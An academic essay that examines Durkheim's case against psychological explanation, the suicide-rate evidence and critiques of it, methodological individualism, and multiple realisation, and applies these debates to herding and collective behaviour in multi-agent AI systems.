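In a crowded restaurant, the diners at each table raise their voices to be heard over the other tables. The diners make all of the noise together, but it reaches each table from outside, and the people at any one table cannot end it by speaking softly.

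Durkheim considered the objection that people can also put pressure on themselves. He answered that self-restraint begins inside a person and works outwards, while social constraint works in the opposite direction. This answer does not address the rival explanation, which is that the pressure comes from other people.

Durkheim's better answer appeals to earlier generations, from whom people receive their language, their laws and most of their education. Every society also grew out of an earlier one, so recorded history contains no moment at which separate individuals agreed to start living together. It would therefore be a mistake to explain French law by the wishes of the French people now alive. This argument defeats anyone who explains an institution by the psychology of one person or one generation. But earlier generations were made up of individuals too, so an individualist who cites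 many people, including dead ones and the records they left, can accept all of it.

### The same people, different institutions

Durkheim's best argument is that human nature is much the same everywhere while institutions differ enormously, and that something constant cannot explain a difference. The cause of the difference must therefore lie in social conditions.

Durkheim supports the first premise with the example of race, which many of his contemporaries took to be a matter of inherited psychology. If they were right, institutions should follow race, but he finds that they do not. The city state appeared among the Phoenicians, the Greeks, the Romans and the Kabyles of North Africa. The patriarchal family was strong among both Jews and Hindus but missing among the Slavs, whom he classed as "Aryan" like the Hindus. His racial categories are obsolete, but the argument needs only the premise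 that inborn differences do not match differences in institutions. He also warns against mistaking effects for causes. Writers explained the family by jealousy or filial piety, but these feelings vary so much between societies that the family may have produced them.

This is a sound argument about differences between groups. If two towns have the same kinds of people and only one has blood feuds, human nature alone cannot explain why. But psychology is still relevant. Suppose fires break out in two theatres with similar audiences but different doors, and only one audience jams the exit. The doors explain the difference, but one cannot explain the jam without mentioning that people run from fire. Lukes argues more generally that every theory about societies presupposes one about individuals, because the effect of a social cause depends on how people react to it. Durkheim also leaves out chance.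 Two groups of similar people in similar conditions may become different because of small accidents early on, in which case neither human nature nor social conditions explain the difference.

Lukes also finds four different things that Durkheim rejects under the name of psychology:

- the science of the individual mind
- inborn traits that people have before any social influence
- the intentions and circumstances of particular people
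- mental states and dispositions in general

The argument from constancy works against explanations by inborn traits, but not against explanations by particular intentions and circumstances, because these vary. In a footnote Durkheim admits that statesmen and people of genius can change a society through their individual nature, but he dismisses such cases as accidents of no great importance to sociologists. In an earlier article, *Prolegomena to the Interpretation of Durkheim* (1971), Lukes finds ambiguous concepts, sharp dichotomies and some characteristic bad arguments in Durkheim's work, and adds that Durkheim's extreme way of putting things often distorted what he meant.

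Researchers can make the first premise literally true for AI agents by running them all on the same weights, but it becomes false again when a developer gives some of them a new model.

### Durkheim as a theorist of emergence

Sawyer (2005) reads Durkheim more sympathetically in *Durkheim's theory of social emergence*. In Sawyer's account, most nineteenth-century philosophers either reduced society to individuals or treated it as an organism. Sawyer thinks Durkheim was looking for a third possibility, in which social phenomena emerge from individuals and in turn affect them. Philosophers call this effect of social phenomena on individuals "downward causation".

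Sawyer's reading fits what Durkheim wrote better than the common complaint that he imagined society as a thing existing apart from people. In the preface to the second edition, Durkheim grants that a society contains only individuals, and protests that critics had accused him of believing in a separate social substance. But Sawyer's reading also makes the rule harder to defend. If social facts emerge from individuals, some of their causes lie among individuals, and under the rule sociologists are not supposed to look there. A defender would have to show that these individual-level details do not matter, perhaps because many different arrangements of individuals would produce the same social fact. Durkheim did not argue this way. He even rejected Mill's view that one effect can have several causes, and concluded that if suicide seems to have several, there must be several kinds of suicide.

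### Suicide as the test case

In 1897 Durkheim applied his method to an act that seems as private as any. *Suicide* is about the rate, meaning the number of suicides per million inhabitants in a year, and not about why any particular person died. The best-known chapter compares religions:

| Suicides per million inhabitants | Mostly Protestant | Mixed | Mostly Catholic |
|---|---|---|---|
| European states | 190 | 96 | 58 |
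| Bavarian provinces | 192 | 135 | 75 |
| Swiss cantons | 326 | 212 | 87 |

(The Bavarian figures leave out children under 15, so they are not comparable with the others.)

Durkheim put little weight on comparisons between states, because countries such as Spain and Prussia differ in much besides religion. He preferred comparisons within one country. Switzerland was especially useful because it let him separate religion from language. In the French-speaking cantons, the suicide rate was 83 in Catholic cantons and 453 in Protestant ones. In the German-speaking cantons, it was 87 in Catholic cantons and 293 in Protestant ones.

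Both churches condemned suicide, in Durkheim's view equally strongly, so he did not think the prohibition could explain the gap. He argued that the essential difference is that Protestants may interpret the Bible for themselves, and he took this as a sign that they share fewer beliefs and practices. Such a church is less integrated, meaning that it ties its members less closely to a shared life, and he thought people with weaker ties are more likely to kill themselves. Jews usually had the lowest rates, although many of them lived in cities and did intellectual work, both of which he associated with more suicide. He explained their low rates by the hostility around them, which had forced them into close communities. England had about 80 suicides per million, against 140 to 400 in Protestant Germany, and its church had a hierarchy and more clergy for each worshipper. According to the detailed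 contents of *Suicide*, he found the same pattern outside religion. Family life protected married people, more so in larger and closer families, and the suicide rate fell during political and national crises, which draw people together.

Durkheim could adjust his explanation to fit cases that seemed to contradict it. Norway and Sweden were Protestant but had only moderate suicide rates, of 90 to 100 per million. He replied that this was high for countries of their "modest rank" among civilised peoples. He could not settle the matter by measuring integration directly, because he had only signs of it, such as the number of clergy.

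### How Durkheim ruled out individual causes

Before he turned to religion, Durkheim spent the first part of the book eliminating other explanations. His method was to check whether the suicide rate rises and falls with the supposed cause:

- Insanity: the two rates did not vary together by sex, religion, age or country.
- Alcohol: the map of suicide did not match the maps of drunken offences, alcoholic insanity or consumption.
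- Race: Germans had a strong tendency to suicide in Germany but lost it when they lived elsewhere.
- Heredity: it could not explain why women inherited the tendency less often than men, or why suicide becomes more common with age.
- Temperature: the monthly number of suicides followed the length of the day and not the heat. Durkheim attributed this to social life, which is busiest in daylight.
- Imitation: suicide can spread from one person to another, but he saw no clear trace of this on the maps.

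These comparisons prove less than he thought. Suppose that depression makes a person ten times as likely to die by suicide, and that one person in ten is depressed in every province. Depressed people will then account for just over half of all suicides, but the map will show no relation between depression and suicide, because depression is equally common everywhere. At best, Durkheim had ruled out insanity as an explanation of the differences between provinces, but it could still be a cause of most of the deaths.

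Durkheim might have answered that he only wanted to explain differences in suicide rates. Lukes replies that even a theory of suicide rates has to explain why people kill themselves, and that Durkheim relied on an unexamined theory of how social ties affect a person's mental health. Durkheim had set aside the official statistics on motives because he distrusted them and did not think they gave the true causes. He may have been right to do so, but he had no better evidence about motives.

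### From the rates of groups to individuals

The reverse inference, from the rates of groups to the behaviour of individuals, is also unsafe. Suppose a province is nine-tenths Protestant and has 190 suicides per million inhabitants. Its Protestants might have a rate of 100 and its Catholics, an isolated minority, a rate of 1,000. Treating data about groups as if they were data about individuals is called the "ecological fallacy", for which sociologists usually cite a 1950 article by William Robinson. Van Poppel and Day (1996), in *A Test of Durkheim's Theory of Suicide*, call it a major limitation of Durkheim's analysis and of many later ones.

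The objection applies to Durkheim's table of states, provinces and cantons, but he also printed twelve sets of suicide rates that observers had calculated from the religion of the people who died. Protestants had a higher rate than Catholics in all twelve. In Prussia between 1849 and 1855, for example, there were 160 suicides per million Protestants and 50 per million Catholics. Van Poppel and Day note two weaknesses in such figures from that period: nobody had adjusted them for age, and they did not rest on medical certificates.

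Even accurate figures of this kind could not show that integration is the cause. Integration is a property of a community, but being a Protestant is a property of a person, so Protestants could die by suicide more often because their communities are looser, as Durkheim thought, or because of something each Protestant believes. Telling these apart would require comparing people of the same religion in different communities. Durkheim came close to this when he asked whether Catholics had low rates only because they were often a minority. In Prussia, where Catholics were a third of the population, Protestants died by suicide about three times as often as Catholics, but in almost entirely Catholic Austria they did so only about one and a half times as often. Durkheim accepted that being in a minority might have some effect, but insisted that most of the gap had other causes.

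### What doctors wrote on the certificate

All of this assumes that officials counted the suicides of both religions equally well. The Dutch authorities happened to record religion together with cause of death from 1905 to 1910, and van Poppel and Day used these records to test the assumption. After they adjusted for age, the suicide rate of Catholic men was 47% of the Protestant rate, and that of Catholic women 35%. But Catholics had far more deaths in the vaguest categories:

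| Catholic death rate (Protestant rate = 1) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Sudden death | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| Ill-defined or unspecified cause | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| All causes | 1.16 | 1.16 |

They conclude that recording practices explain the entire gap in suicide. Catholic families certainly had a motive to hide suicides, because they feared that the church would refuse to bury the dead person in consecrated ground. A Catholic doctor who was unsure of the cause of death might spare them by recording a different one.

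The conclusion goes further than the Dutch records, which show that misreporting could easily have produced Durkheim's gap but not that it did. The width of van Poppel and Day's confidence intervals implies roughly 340 recorded suicides among Catholic men and about 9,000 deaths from ill-defined causes. There would have to be some 380 more suicides among Catholic men to match the Protestant rate, but their excess of ill-defined deaths was more than 4,000. Even if doctors hid all the missing suicides in that category, these would make up less than a tenth of the excess. Something else, perhaps less thorough medical care in Catholic districts, must account for the rest and might account for the whole excess.

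Later international statistics have the same problem. *Religious Sanctions and Rates of Suicide Worldwide* found lower average rates in countries with religious sanctions against suicide, especially for women, but these countries were also less likely to report any rate to the World Health Organization.

If misreporting does explain the gap between the official rates, the gap would still have a social cause, though not the one Durkheim gave. A doctor who conceals a suicide because of the parish's burial rules is responding to a social fact, so misreporting would not show that individual psychology explains the gap.

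The best support for Durkheim comes from a study that compares people of the same religion in different places. In *Denomination, Religious Context, and Suicide*, van Tubergen, te Grotenhuis and Ultee used data on individual suicides in the Netherlands from 1936 to 1973. The more religious people a municipality had, the lower the risk of suicide was for members of every denomination and for people who belonged to no church. A person's own faith cannot explain why unbelievers were safer in religious towns. Durkheim's theory predicts this kind of pattern, in which a fact about the community affects individuals over and above their own characteristics. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because religious towns differ from other towns in many ways, and doctors there may have been reluctant to record any death as a suicide. The study also doesn't show how the community has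 its effect. Neighbours might support one another, or they might condemn suicide so strongly that even unbelievers are influenced. Either way, the effect would pass through what individuals feel and do, so the finding supports Durkheim's interest in communities more than his ban on psychological explanation.

### A science without experiments

In chapter 6 of *The Rules of Sociological Method* Durkheim writes that social phenomena "clearly rule out any control by the experimenter". Sociologists can therefore only compare the cases that history provides and look for facts that vary together. He knew that such correlations can mislead. Suicide varied with education, but he concluded that education did not cause suicide and that the decline of traditional religion caused both. He could test this conclusion only with more comparisons.

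Durkheim could not inspect the minds of the people he studied, so he could not check whether a loosely knit church leaves its members with weaker ties to life. He could not copy a Protestant and raise one copy in a Catholic village to separate the effects of the person from those of the community. Nor could he rerun a canton's history to see whether its institutions would develop the same way again. Under his rule, sociologists were to do without knowledge of individuals at a time when they had almost no reliable way to get it.

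## Explaining a group through its members

Durkheim's opponents agreed that individuals were hard to study, but they denied that sociologists could explain anything without referring to them. The best known in France was the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who thought that customs, beliefs and inventions spread because people imitate one another. He saw a language, for example, as countless acts of copying between particular people. When Durkheim concluded that "only society remains" as the source of social pressure, Tarde replied that nothing social remains without individuals.

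Imitation can account for much of what Durkheim meant by calling social facts external. A child finds French already in use because its parents and neighbours speak it, and they copied it from others. But people copy some more than others, and Tarde held that they mostly copy those of higher rank. Since rank is a fact about a society, an explanation by imitation also relies on the kind of fact that Durkheim wanted sociologists to start from.

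### Reasons and incentives

Max Weber, the German sociologist who gave individualism its classic form in 1922, started from individuals because only individuals do things for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains that Weber reserved the word "action" for behaviour with a motive we can understand. Coughing is just behaviour, but apologising for the cough is an action. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the same idea to prices. The price of wheat may follow the date of the first frost, but we understand this only when we know what buyers and sellers are doing. An early frost shrinks the harvest, so sellers compete less for buyers and buyers compete more for wheat.

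This view allows a person's reasons to be social to any degree, provided that the explanation works through those reasons. Weber did not picture people as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had proposed to consider them, as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another.

The best practical argument for individualism is that it catches a common mistake, which is to assume that a group's common interest explains what each member does. Some Marxists explained unemployment by saying that capitalists keep a reserve of jobless workers to hold wages down. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster asked why any single capitalist would help to do this. An employer who hires another profitable worker keeps the profit, while the resulting rise in wages falls mostly on competitors. The same mistake is easy to make about AI agents that set prices for competing shops.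 High prices may suit all the shops, but each agent could win customers by undercutting the others, so an explanation of high prices has to include why it doesn't.

Weber's demand for understandable motives is harder to apply to AI agents, because it is unclear whether they have any. An individualist can drop the demand and ask only for an agent's response policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, including social ones. But this weakens the case for stopping at the individual. If only causes matter, an explanation could go further down, to the brain or to a model's weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this problem for Karl Popper, who defended individualism but thought that social scientists look for causes just as physicists do.

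### How far down an explanation has to go

Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins called explanations of one large-scale phenomenon by another, such as inflation by full employment, "half-way" explanations. He wrote in 1957 that we reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when we have deduced the phenomenon from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. These individuals may be anonymous and typical, so the explanation does not need details about each actual person.

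Watkins allowed that half-way explanations could be true, so it is less clear why anyone must go further. Violent crime fell steeply in the United States during the 1990s, in cities with very different styles of policing. Suppose criminologists traced the whole fall to a decline in the number of young men. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which uses this example, points out that this finding would be a real discovery even if nobody knew what offenders were thinking. Interviews with offenders might add very little, since every crime could have its own motive.

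Another objection is that the supposedly rock-bottom facts about individuals already include social facts. The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum imagined a Martian who watches one man pass a piece of paper through iron bars to another, who marks it. The Martian understands the scene once someone explains that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip. But nobody can be a bank teller unless there are banks. Likewise, the log of a software team may show that one agent sent the word "approved" to another. This counts as approving a code change only because the project has a rule that changes need a reviewer's consent.

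In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Lukes (1968) argued that individualists face a dilemma. He ranked descriptions of individuals from least to most social: brain states; aggression; cooperation and esteem; and cashing cheques, saluting and voting. If individualists forbid the last kind, they rule out most of the explanations that sociologists and everyone else give. If they allow it, they can mention the bank teller but not the bank, a restriction Lukes calls "a futile linguistic purism".

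Individualists reply that they never wanted to forbid such words. In a discussion with Lukes in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, Bulle and Di Iorio say that this reading is hard to reconcile with what individualist social scientists did. *What Is Methodological Individualism?* (Bulle, 2025) traces the doctrine to Weber and two of his contemporaries, who held that individuals cause social events but act on meanings that society has constructed. Bulle adds that Watkins departed from this older version. The reply seems right about Weber. It also makes individualism more modest, because an explanation may now contain any number of social facts as long as the actions of individuals are one of its steps.

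### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman drew this kind of explanation as a diagram, which sociologists call Coleman's boat because of its shape. A social condition is at the top left and a later one is at the top right. One arrow leads down from the first condition to each individual's situation, another leads along the bottom from that situation to what the individual does, and a third leads up from everyone's actions to the later condition. A fourth arrow runs straight across the top and stands for what Watkins called a half-way explanation.

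An experiment with AI agents shows what each arrow involves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a study in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent picked four of 48 titles, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents saw only the titles. In eight others, 720 agents took turns and also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in a fresh random order for every agent. In the remaining eight, agents saw the same counts, but the list was sorted by popularity.

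Take one agent in a world with visible counts. The social condition is the current list of counts.

- Down: the software copies the counts into the agent's prompt, so the group's past becomes part of this agent's situation.
- Along the bottom: the agent picks four titles, reads the lyrics and recommends, say, two of the songs.
- Up: the software adds one to the count of each of those two songs, and the next agent sees the new list.

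When agents could not see counts, two random halves of the population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. When agents could see counts, the shares differed far more between parallel worlds, even though the model and the songs were the same. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal to agents who saw no counts did. This held for all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity, and for 12 of them when it was not.

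Durkheim could sum this up with the arrow across the top, from an early lead to later popularity. An early lead does cause later popularity in these populations, but the strength of the effect depends on their members. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far visible counts moved a model's recommendations from those it made without them. With a sorted list, the average distance was 3.2 times as large for ordinary models as for models that reason at length before they answer. In the original Music Lab, people's choices moved back towards the more appealing songs in 15 of 16 worlds. The AI agents showed no such consistent correction, though the comparison is rough because the people heard different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. Predicting whether an early lead will last in a new population therefore requires knowing something about its members, as individualists say.

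Durkheim is right, however, about why one song won in the third world and another in the fourth. The earlier state of the counts explains the difference. Nothing about the agents does, since both worlds used the same model and drew their agents' assigned personalities in the same way. An individualist can trace those counts to earlier choices, but the later agents saw only the totals.

The upward arrow is easy to overlook, but the way recommendations are combined can change the outcome. Suppose 40 agents vote for plan A, 35 for plan B and 25 for plan C, and those who prefer C rank B second. A wins if the plan with the most votes is chosen, but B wins a run-off between the top two by 60 to 40. The agents' preferences are the same in both cases, so explaining the outcome also requires the voting rule, which is not a property of any single agent.

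### Growing a pattern from local rules

Computer simulation lets researchers test whether the individual behaviour proposed in an explanation actually produces the group pattern. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of what he called generative social science, held that researchers have not explained how a pattern emerges unless they have produced it by simulating individuals who follow local rules.

The economist Thomas Schelling published the standard illustration in 1971. Households of two colours live on a grid with some empty squares. Each household stays if at least a certain share of its neighbours, for example a third, are its own colour, and otherwise it moves. No household objects to being in a minority, yet the colours usually separate into large blocks. One household's move can cause others to move. A blue household with three blue neighbours out of eight stays, but if one of them leaves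 and a red household moves in, only two of its eight neighbours are blue. It then moves too, which may leave another blue household with less than a third.

Schelling's model shows that a city can become sharply divided even if none of its residents want it divided. It doesn't show why any actual city is divided. Banks that refuse loans to black families, laws about who may live where, and differences in income can each produce a similar pattern. Reproducing a pattern in a simulation shows that a cause is sufficient, but several causes may each be sufficient. To find the actual one, researchers need evidence that distinguishes between them, such as whether families moved because of their neighbours or because they could not get a mortgage.

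Failing to grow a pattern can be informative too. Epstein reported on a simulation of the Anasazi, a farming people who abandoned their settlements in the American Southwest. He found that the food supply could not fully explain why they left, and concluded that institutions or other cultural factors probably played a part. So this bottom-up method pointed to the kind of cause Durkheim favoured.

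Many social scientists regard such simulations, known as agent-based models, as individualism in practice. Kincaid and Zahle (2022), in *Are ABM explanations in the social sciences inevitably individualist?*, argue that they need not be. They distinguish six versions of individualism, each of which lets an explanation mention more than the one before:

1. individuals and the traits they have on their own, such as a work ethic
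2. their physical surroundings as well
3. their relations to other individuals, including roles such as buyer and seller
4. institutions, but only as a fixed background to what individuals do
5. social phenomena that actively cause individuals to act, as in Coleman's diagram
6. smaller groups, such as firms, in the place of individuals

An agent-based model can break the rules of all six. One model of an economy contains savers, banks and a regulator whose rules change what the banks do, so one institution acts on another. The agents in such a model also don't have to be people. In a simulation of how zones of peace develop between democracies, the agents are states, and the model includes no individual people.

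The list shows how far individualists have moved. Durkheim's argument that human nature cannot explain why institutions differ is aimed at the first version, which few individualists hold today. Someone who accepts the fifth version already agrees with Durkheim that social facts affect people. They still dispute whether an explanation that runs across the top of Coleman's diagram can ever be complete. Kincaid and Zahle think it sometimes can, but their paper establishes only that simulations do not settle the matter in the individualist's favour.

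### Agentic microphysics and the news feed

Pierucci and colleagues, in *Agentic Microphysics*, bring the generative method to AI safety. They look for explanations in the rules of interaction: who can message whom, which outputs are visible and how soon, who acts first, what agents remember, and what tools they have. Developers choose all of these, so a harmful pattern that arises from them may be preventable by design. The proposed method has five stages:

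1. Choose a risk, such as collusion or polarisation.
2. State exactly which local rules and conditions might be enough to produce it.
3. Build a population with those rules, see whether the pattern appears, and vary the conditions to find thresholds.
4. Test remedies in the same population, on the models or on the rules of interaction.
5. Compare the results with data from systems that people actually use.

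The last stage answers the objection about Schelling's model. *Agentic Microphysics* requires an explanation to reproduce the pattern, identify the process behind it, and fit evidence from outside the simulation.

In the researchers' own experiment, agents without memory browsed a feed of 48 items, in the style of the forum Moltbook, and decided which ones to endorse. The software reshuffled the items at every visit. Depending on the condition, agents saw no earlier endorsements, the real numbers, or numbers that the researchers had planted. The experiment tested whether agents herd, meaning that they converge on the same items because of what others have done, and if so, whether visible popularity or position in the feed is responsible.

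Position mattered far more. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few places, and they almost never chose an item near the bottom, however many endorsements it displayed. Near the top, they chose an item with some endorsements more often than one with none, but additional endorsements made no consistent difference. An attacker who controls the ranking could therefore direct a whole population's attention without writing anything persuasive.

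This is good evidence about where agents look, but a preference for the top of the feed doesn't produce herding by itself. If the platform shuffles the 48 items for every visit, 1,600 visits with three endorsements each will give every item about 100 endorsements. The agents converge only if the platform shows them all the same order, so the collective pattern depends on a fact about the platform as well as on the agents' shared disposition to read from the top.

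Other experiments only partly support the result. On the simulated social media feed in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), agents responded to 85% of ordinary posts in the top position but to only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. In contrast, most of the models Hashemi and colleagues tested chose about equally from all 48 places when no counts were visible. They still herded when counts appeared beside titles in random order. The difference may come from the task, since Hashemi's agents had to pick exactly four titles and so had a reason to read the whole list.

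Agents can crowd onto a few items for at least two reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If they crowd because of the items' positions, giving every agent its own random order should prevent it. Random ordering did not prevent the cascades in the song experiment, where the obvious remedy is to hide the counts. An engineer who has seen only that the agents crowded would not know which remedy to try.

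*Agentic Microphysics* partly agrees with each camp. It adopts a form of methodological individualism, but it denies that explanations must reduce to the individual level, and it treats networks and rules of visibility as causes. This puts it about fifth on Kincaid and Zahle's list. Durkheim would have welcomed those causes but disagreed that an explanation is incomplete until someone has described the interaction that leads from the cause to the outcome.

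### The agent and its situation

In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) start from an old dispute in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends mainly on their character or on their situation. For an AI agent, they treat what the model learned in training as its character, and its prompt and interactions with other agents as its situation. They want researchers to study how the two combine. They also propose a "sociology of machines" with its own theories, and methods for tracing causes and measuring the flow of information between agents.

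Their definition of a group that learns by interacting shows where the individual ends and the group begins. At each step, agent *i* arrives at a new state *hᵢ*, which depends on what it observes in its environment, *eᵢ*, and what it receives from other agents, *dᵢ*:

new *hᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*eᵢ*, *dᵢ*)

(*d*₁, …, *dₙ*) = *φ*(*h*₁, …, *hₙ*)

The function *fᵢ* describes one agent, and an individualist could measure it by testing that agent alone with different inputs. The function *φ* turns the states of all the agents into the input each one receives, so it describes the group's channels of communication. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment with political posts, *φ* was the network, and *f* was the probability that an agent shares a post. The group's behaviour follows only from the two functions together.

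Few people would deny that both the agent and its situation matter, so the proposal's value depends on experiments that separate their effects. The song experiment comes close to doing this. It put 13 models into the same three conditions and found that the effect of visible counts depended on the model. It also supports Ferrarotti and colleagues, who reply to people who expect similar training to make all AI groups behave alike that identical agents can still reach different outcomes. Durkheim would have liked the idea of a separate science of machine societies, but he would have objected to giving character an equal place in it, for the same reason that he refused to explain institutions by human nature.

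In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly want to make teams of agents work better. They want developers to change one feature of a team at a time, and credit it only if the team then outperforms a single agent with the same computing budget. They expect holists to object that taking a system apart loses sight of what emerges from the whole. They answer that biologists study single genes to understand life, and that one has to identify the ingredients before seeing how they combine.

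Most of the ingredients in Fan and colleagues' account are not properties of individual agents, although the account sounds like a reply to Durkheim. The design features that a developer fixes in advance are the team's structure, means of communication, diversity and size. Two of these, size and communication, are close to the causes Durkheim gave for the division of labour. Fan and colleagues break down the group's design without reducing the group to its members, and a holist could do the same.

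The comparison with genes also has a weakness well known to biologists, because the effect of one gene often depends on another. Suppose a team of programming agents improves only if it gets a reviewer and the programmers are also told to act on reviews. A developer who tried one change at a time would discard both, because the programmers ignore the reviewer's comments without the instruction and have no comments to act on without the reviewer.

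## Whether a group-level cause can be real

Modern defenders of Durkheim's rule agree with individualists that a group consists only of its members. Durkheim agreed too, but his examples of bronze and living cells did not show why anyone should explain a group by facts about the group. The newer argument, which comes from the philosophy of mind, is that if very many arrangements of members would have produced the same result, the particular arrangement may matter less than what all those arrangements have in common.

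Suppose ten agents vote on whether to release a piece of software, and a program releases it if at least six agree. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of votes, 386 lead to a release. If the software is released, is the cause that at least six agents agreed, or that these particular agents voted as they did?

### One group state, many arrangements

A group's state supervenes on its members if it cannot differ unless something about the members differs too. *Supervenience and social entities* (2011) quotes a definition that adds a second clause, that the facts about individuals fix the facts about the social whole. In the example, write *vᵢ* for the vote of agent *i*. Then

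group state = *g*(*v*₁, …, *v*₁₀),

where *g* gives "at least six agree" or "fewer than six agree". Supervenience means that *g* is a function, so that the same ten votes never go with two different group states. Multiple realisation means that *g* is many-to-one, so that different votes can go with the same state. Here, 386 arrangements realise "at least six agree". None of this is about causes yet. The votes don't bring the majority about a moment later; they make it up.

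It is less obvious that everything about a group supervenes on its members. The philosopher Brian Epstein imagines a power surge ruining the fridges at many Starbucks cafés overnight. The milk spoils, and the company becomes insolvent while its owners, staff and accountants are all asleep. Guala (2022) replies in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* that individualists need to defend supervenience only for the properties that scientists use to predict and explain, and that Epstein has not found a counterexample among those.

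Counterexamples are easy to find with AI agents. If an engineer raises the threshold from six votes to seven, the same ten votes may no longer lead to a release, and someone would cite the threshold to explain the difference. So the lower level has to include both the agents and the software and files that connect them. Most individualists would accept this, since they already allow explanations that refer to people's surroundings.

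### Laws that resist translation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used multiple realisation to argue that sciences such as psychology and economics will not be reduced to physics. His example, in *Special Sciences* (1974), is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but payments made with strings of shells, banknotes or a signed cheque have nothing interesting in common physically.

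To reduce a law of the form "*S*₁ brings about *S*₂" to physics, in the sense Fodor has in mind, one needs three further laws:

1. Something is *S*₁ if and only if it is of physical kind *P*₁.
2. Something is *S*₂ if and only if it is of physical kind *P*₂.
3. *P*₁ brings about *P*₂.

For payments, the only candidate for *P*₁ is a long list joined by "or" (shells or banknotes or signatures, and so on), which Fodor calls wildly disjunctive. He denies that such a list can appear in a law. It is a law that friction causes heat and a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, but he doesn't think it is a law that friction or sunlight causes heat or carbohydrates. So each payment can be a physical event even though "payment" is not a physical kind.

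Kincaid (1986), in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, applied this reasoning to society. He argued that social laws cannot be reduced to laws about individuals, for much the same reasons that psychology cannot be reduced to physics, and that supervenience does not guarantee a full explanation in terms of individuals. Keith Sawyer, who read Durkheim as a theorist of emergence, developed the idea into what he called nonreductive individualism. On this view, only individuals exist, but a property such as being a church can arise from so many combinations of individuals that no law about individuals matches it. Cresswell (2021), in *Sawyer's Theory of Social Causation*, stresses that for Sawyer, researchers have to settle this empirically for each social property.

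The vote among ten agents fails Fodor's test because "at least six of the ten agents vote yes" describes the group's state completely and mentions only agents and votes. The 386 arrangements of votes that fit this description may not even count as different realisations. Guala cites the philosopher Larry Shapiro, who points out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not realise "corkscrew" in two different ways, because both work by being rigid. These arrangements all work in the same way too, by making a counter reach six.

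A settled convention among agents is a better candidate. It may persist in one group because every agent remembers recent rounds, in another because it is written in a shared file, and in a third because one agent corrects the others. A researcher might find that newcomers adopt the settled word in all three groups, but would have trouble stating that finding as a single law about individual agents. The group-level law would have exceptions, since a newcomer without permission to open the shared file will not learn the word from it. Fodor expected such exceptions and thought that the lower-level science would explain them. So even on his view that the sciences are separate, researchers would have to study the individual agents to explain why a group-level law fails.

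### More general is not the same as better

*Methodological Individualism and Explanation*, a quick reply to Kincaid's argument, contends that an individualist can reinterpret talk of social kinds in suitable terms and then explain the phenomena. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, raises the more basic objection that multiple realisation does not rule out lower-level explanations.

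Sober criticizes an example of Hilary Putnam's. A peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought that the sizes and shapes explain this and that a description of every molecule does not, because other molecules in the same shape would have behaved the same way. Sober answers that the molecular description still explains the result, though in more detail than people want, whereas it would be a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green.

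Sober also questions the claim that laws cannot be disjunctive. Saying that water at a certain pressure boils at any temperature above 100°C amounts to saying that it boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. The voting threshold is disjunctive in the same way.

Detail can also be useful. If two different substances in cigarette smoke cause cancer, "smoking causes cancer" is true and general, but an oncologist still wants to know which substance a patient inhaled. When a group state *G* has two realisations, *A*₁ and *A*₂, the probability of an outcome *Q* is a weighted average:

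Pr(*Q* | *G*) = Pr(*Q* | *A*₁) Pr(*A*₁ | *G*) + Pr(*Q* | *A*₂) Pr(*A*₂ | *G*).

Suppose that when a team of agents agrees unanimously on an answer, the answer is wrong 2% of the time if each agent has checked it independently, and 20% of the time if the others have copied the first agent. If the two cases are equally common, unanimous teams are wrong 11% of the time. If copying later accounts for nine cases in ten, the figure rises to 18%. A safety engineer who knew only the group-level figure of 11% would have had no warning of the rise.

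Sober adds that the lower level is complete in a way that the higher level is not. Because the members' states fix the group's state,

Pr(*Q* | members' states and group state) = Pr(*Q* | members' states).

Someone who knows everything about a group's members, including their connections, cannot improve a prediction by also learning the state of the group. But if all they know is that a team was unanimous, learning whether its members had copied would improve the prediction a good deal.

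Sober thinks that breadth and depth are both virtues in an explanation and that choosing between them is a matter of taste, so he does not conclude that lower-level explanations are better. This seems right when the choice is between two true explanations of something that has already happened. An engineer who wants to prevent the next case has less freedom to choose, because a remedy for copying will not help teams that checked independently and were still wrong.

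### Kim's exclusion argument

If the members' states are enough to predict the outcome, it is hard to see what remains for the group's state to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about minds and brains. List, in *Causation and causal explanation*, notes that arguments of this kind also apply to social systems. For a group, the argument goes as follows:

1. The group's state supervenes on the states of its members and their connections.
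2. The group's state is not identical to the particular member states that realise it, since others could have realised it.
3. Those member states are sufficient for the outcome.
4. If one property is sufficient for an outcome, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that outcome. (This is the exclusion principle.)
5. So the group's state does not cause the outcome.

In the vote, the ten ballots and the counting program were sufficient for the release, so the majority did not cause it.

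Kim allowed an exception for outcomes with two independent sufficient causes, as when two assassins hit the same victim at once. The exception doesn't apply to the majority and the votes, because the majority could not exist without the votes.

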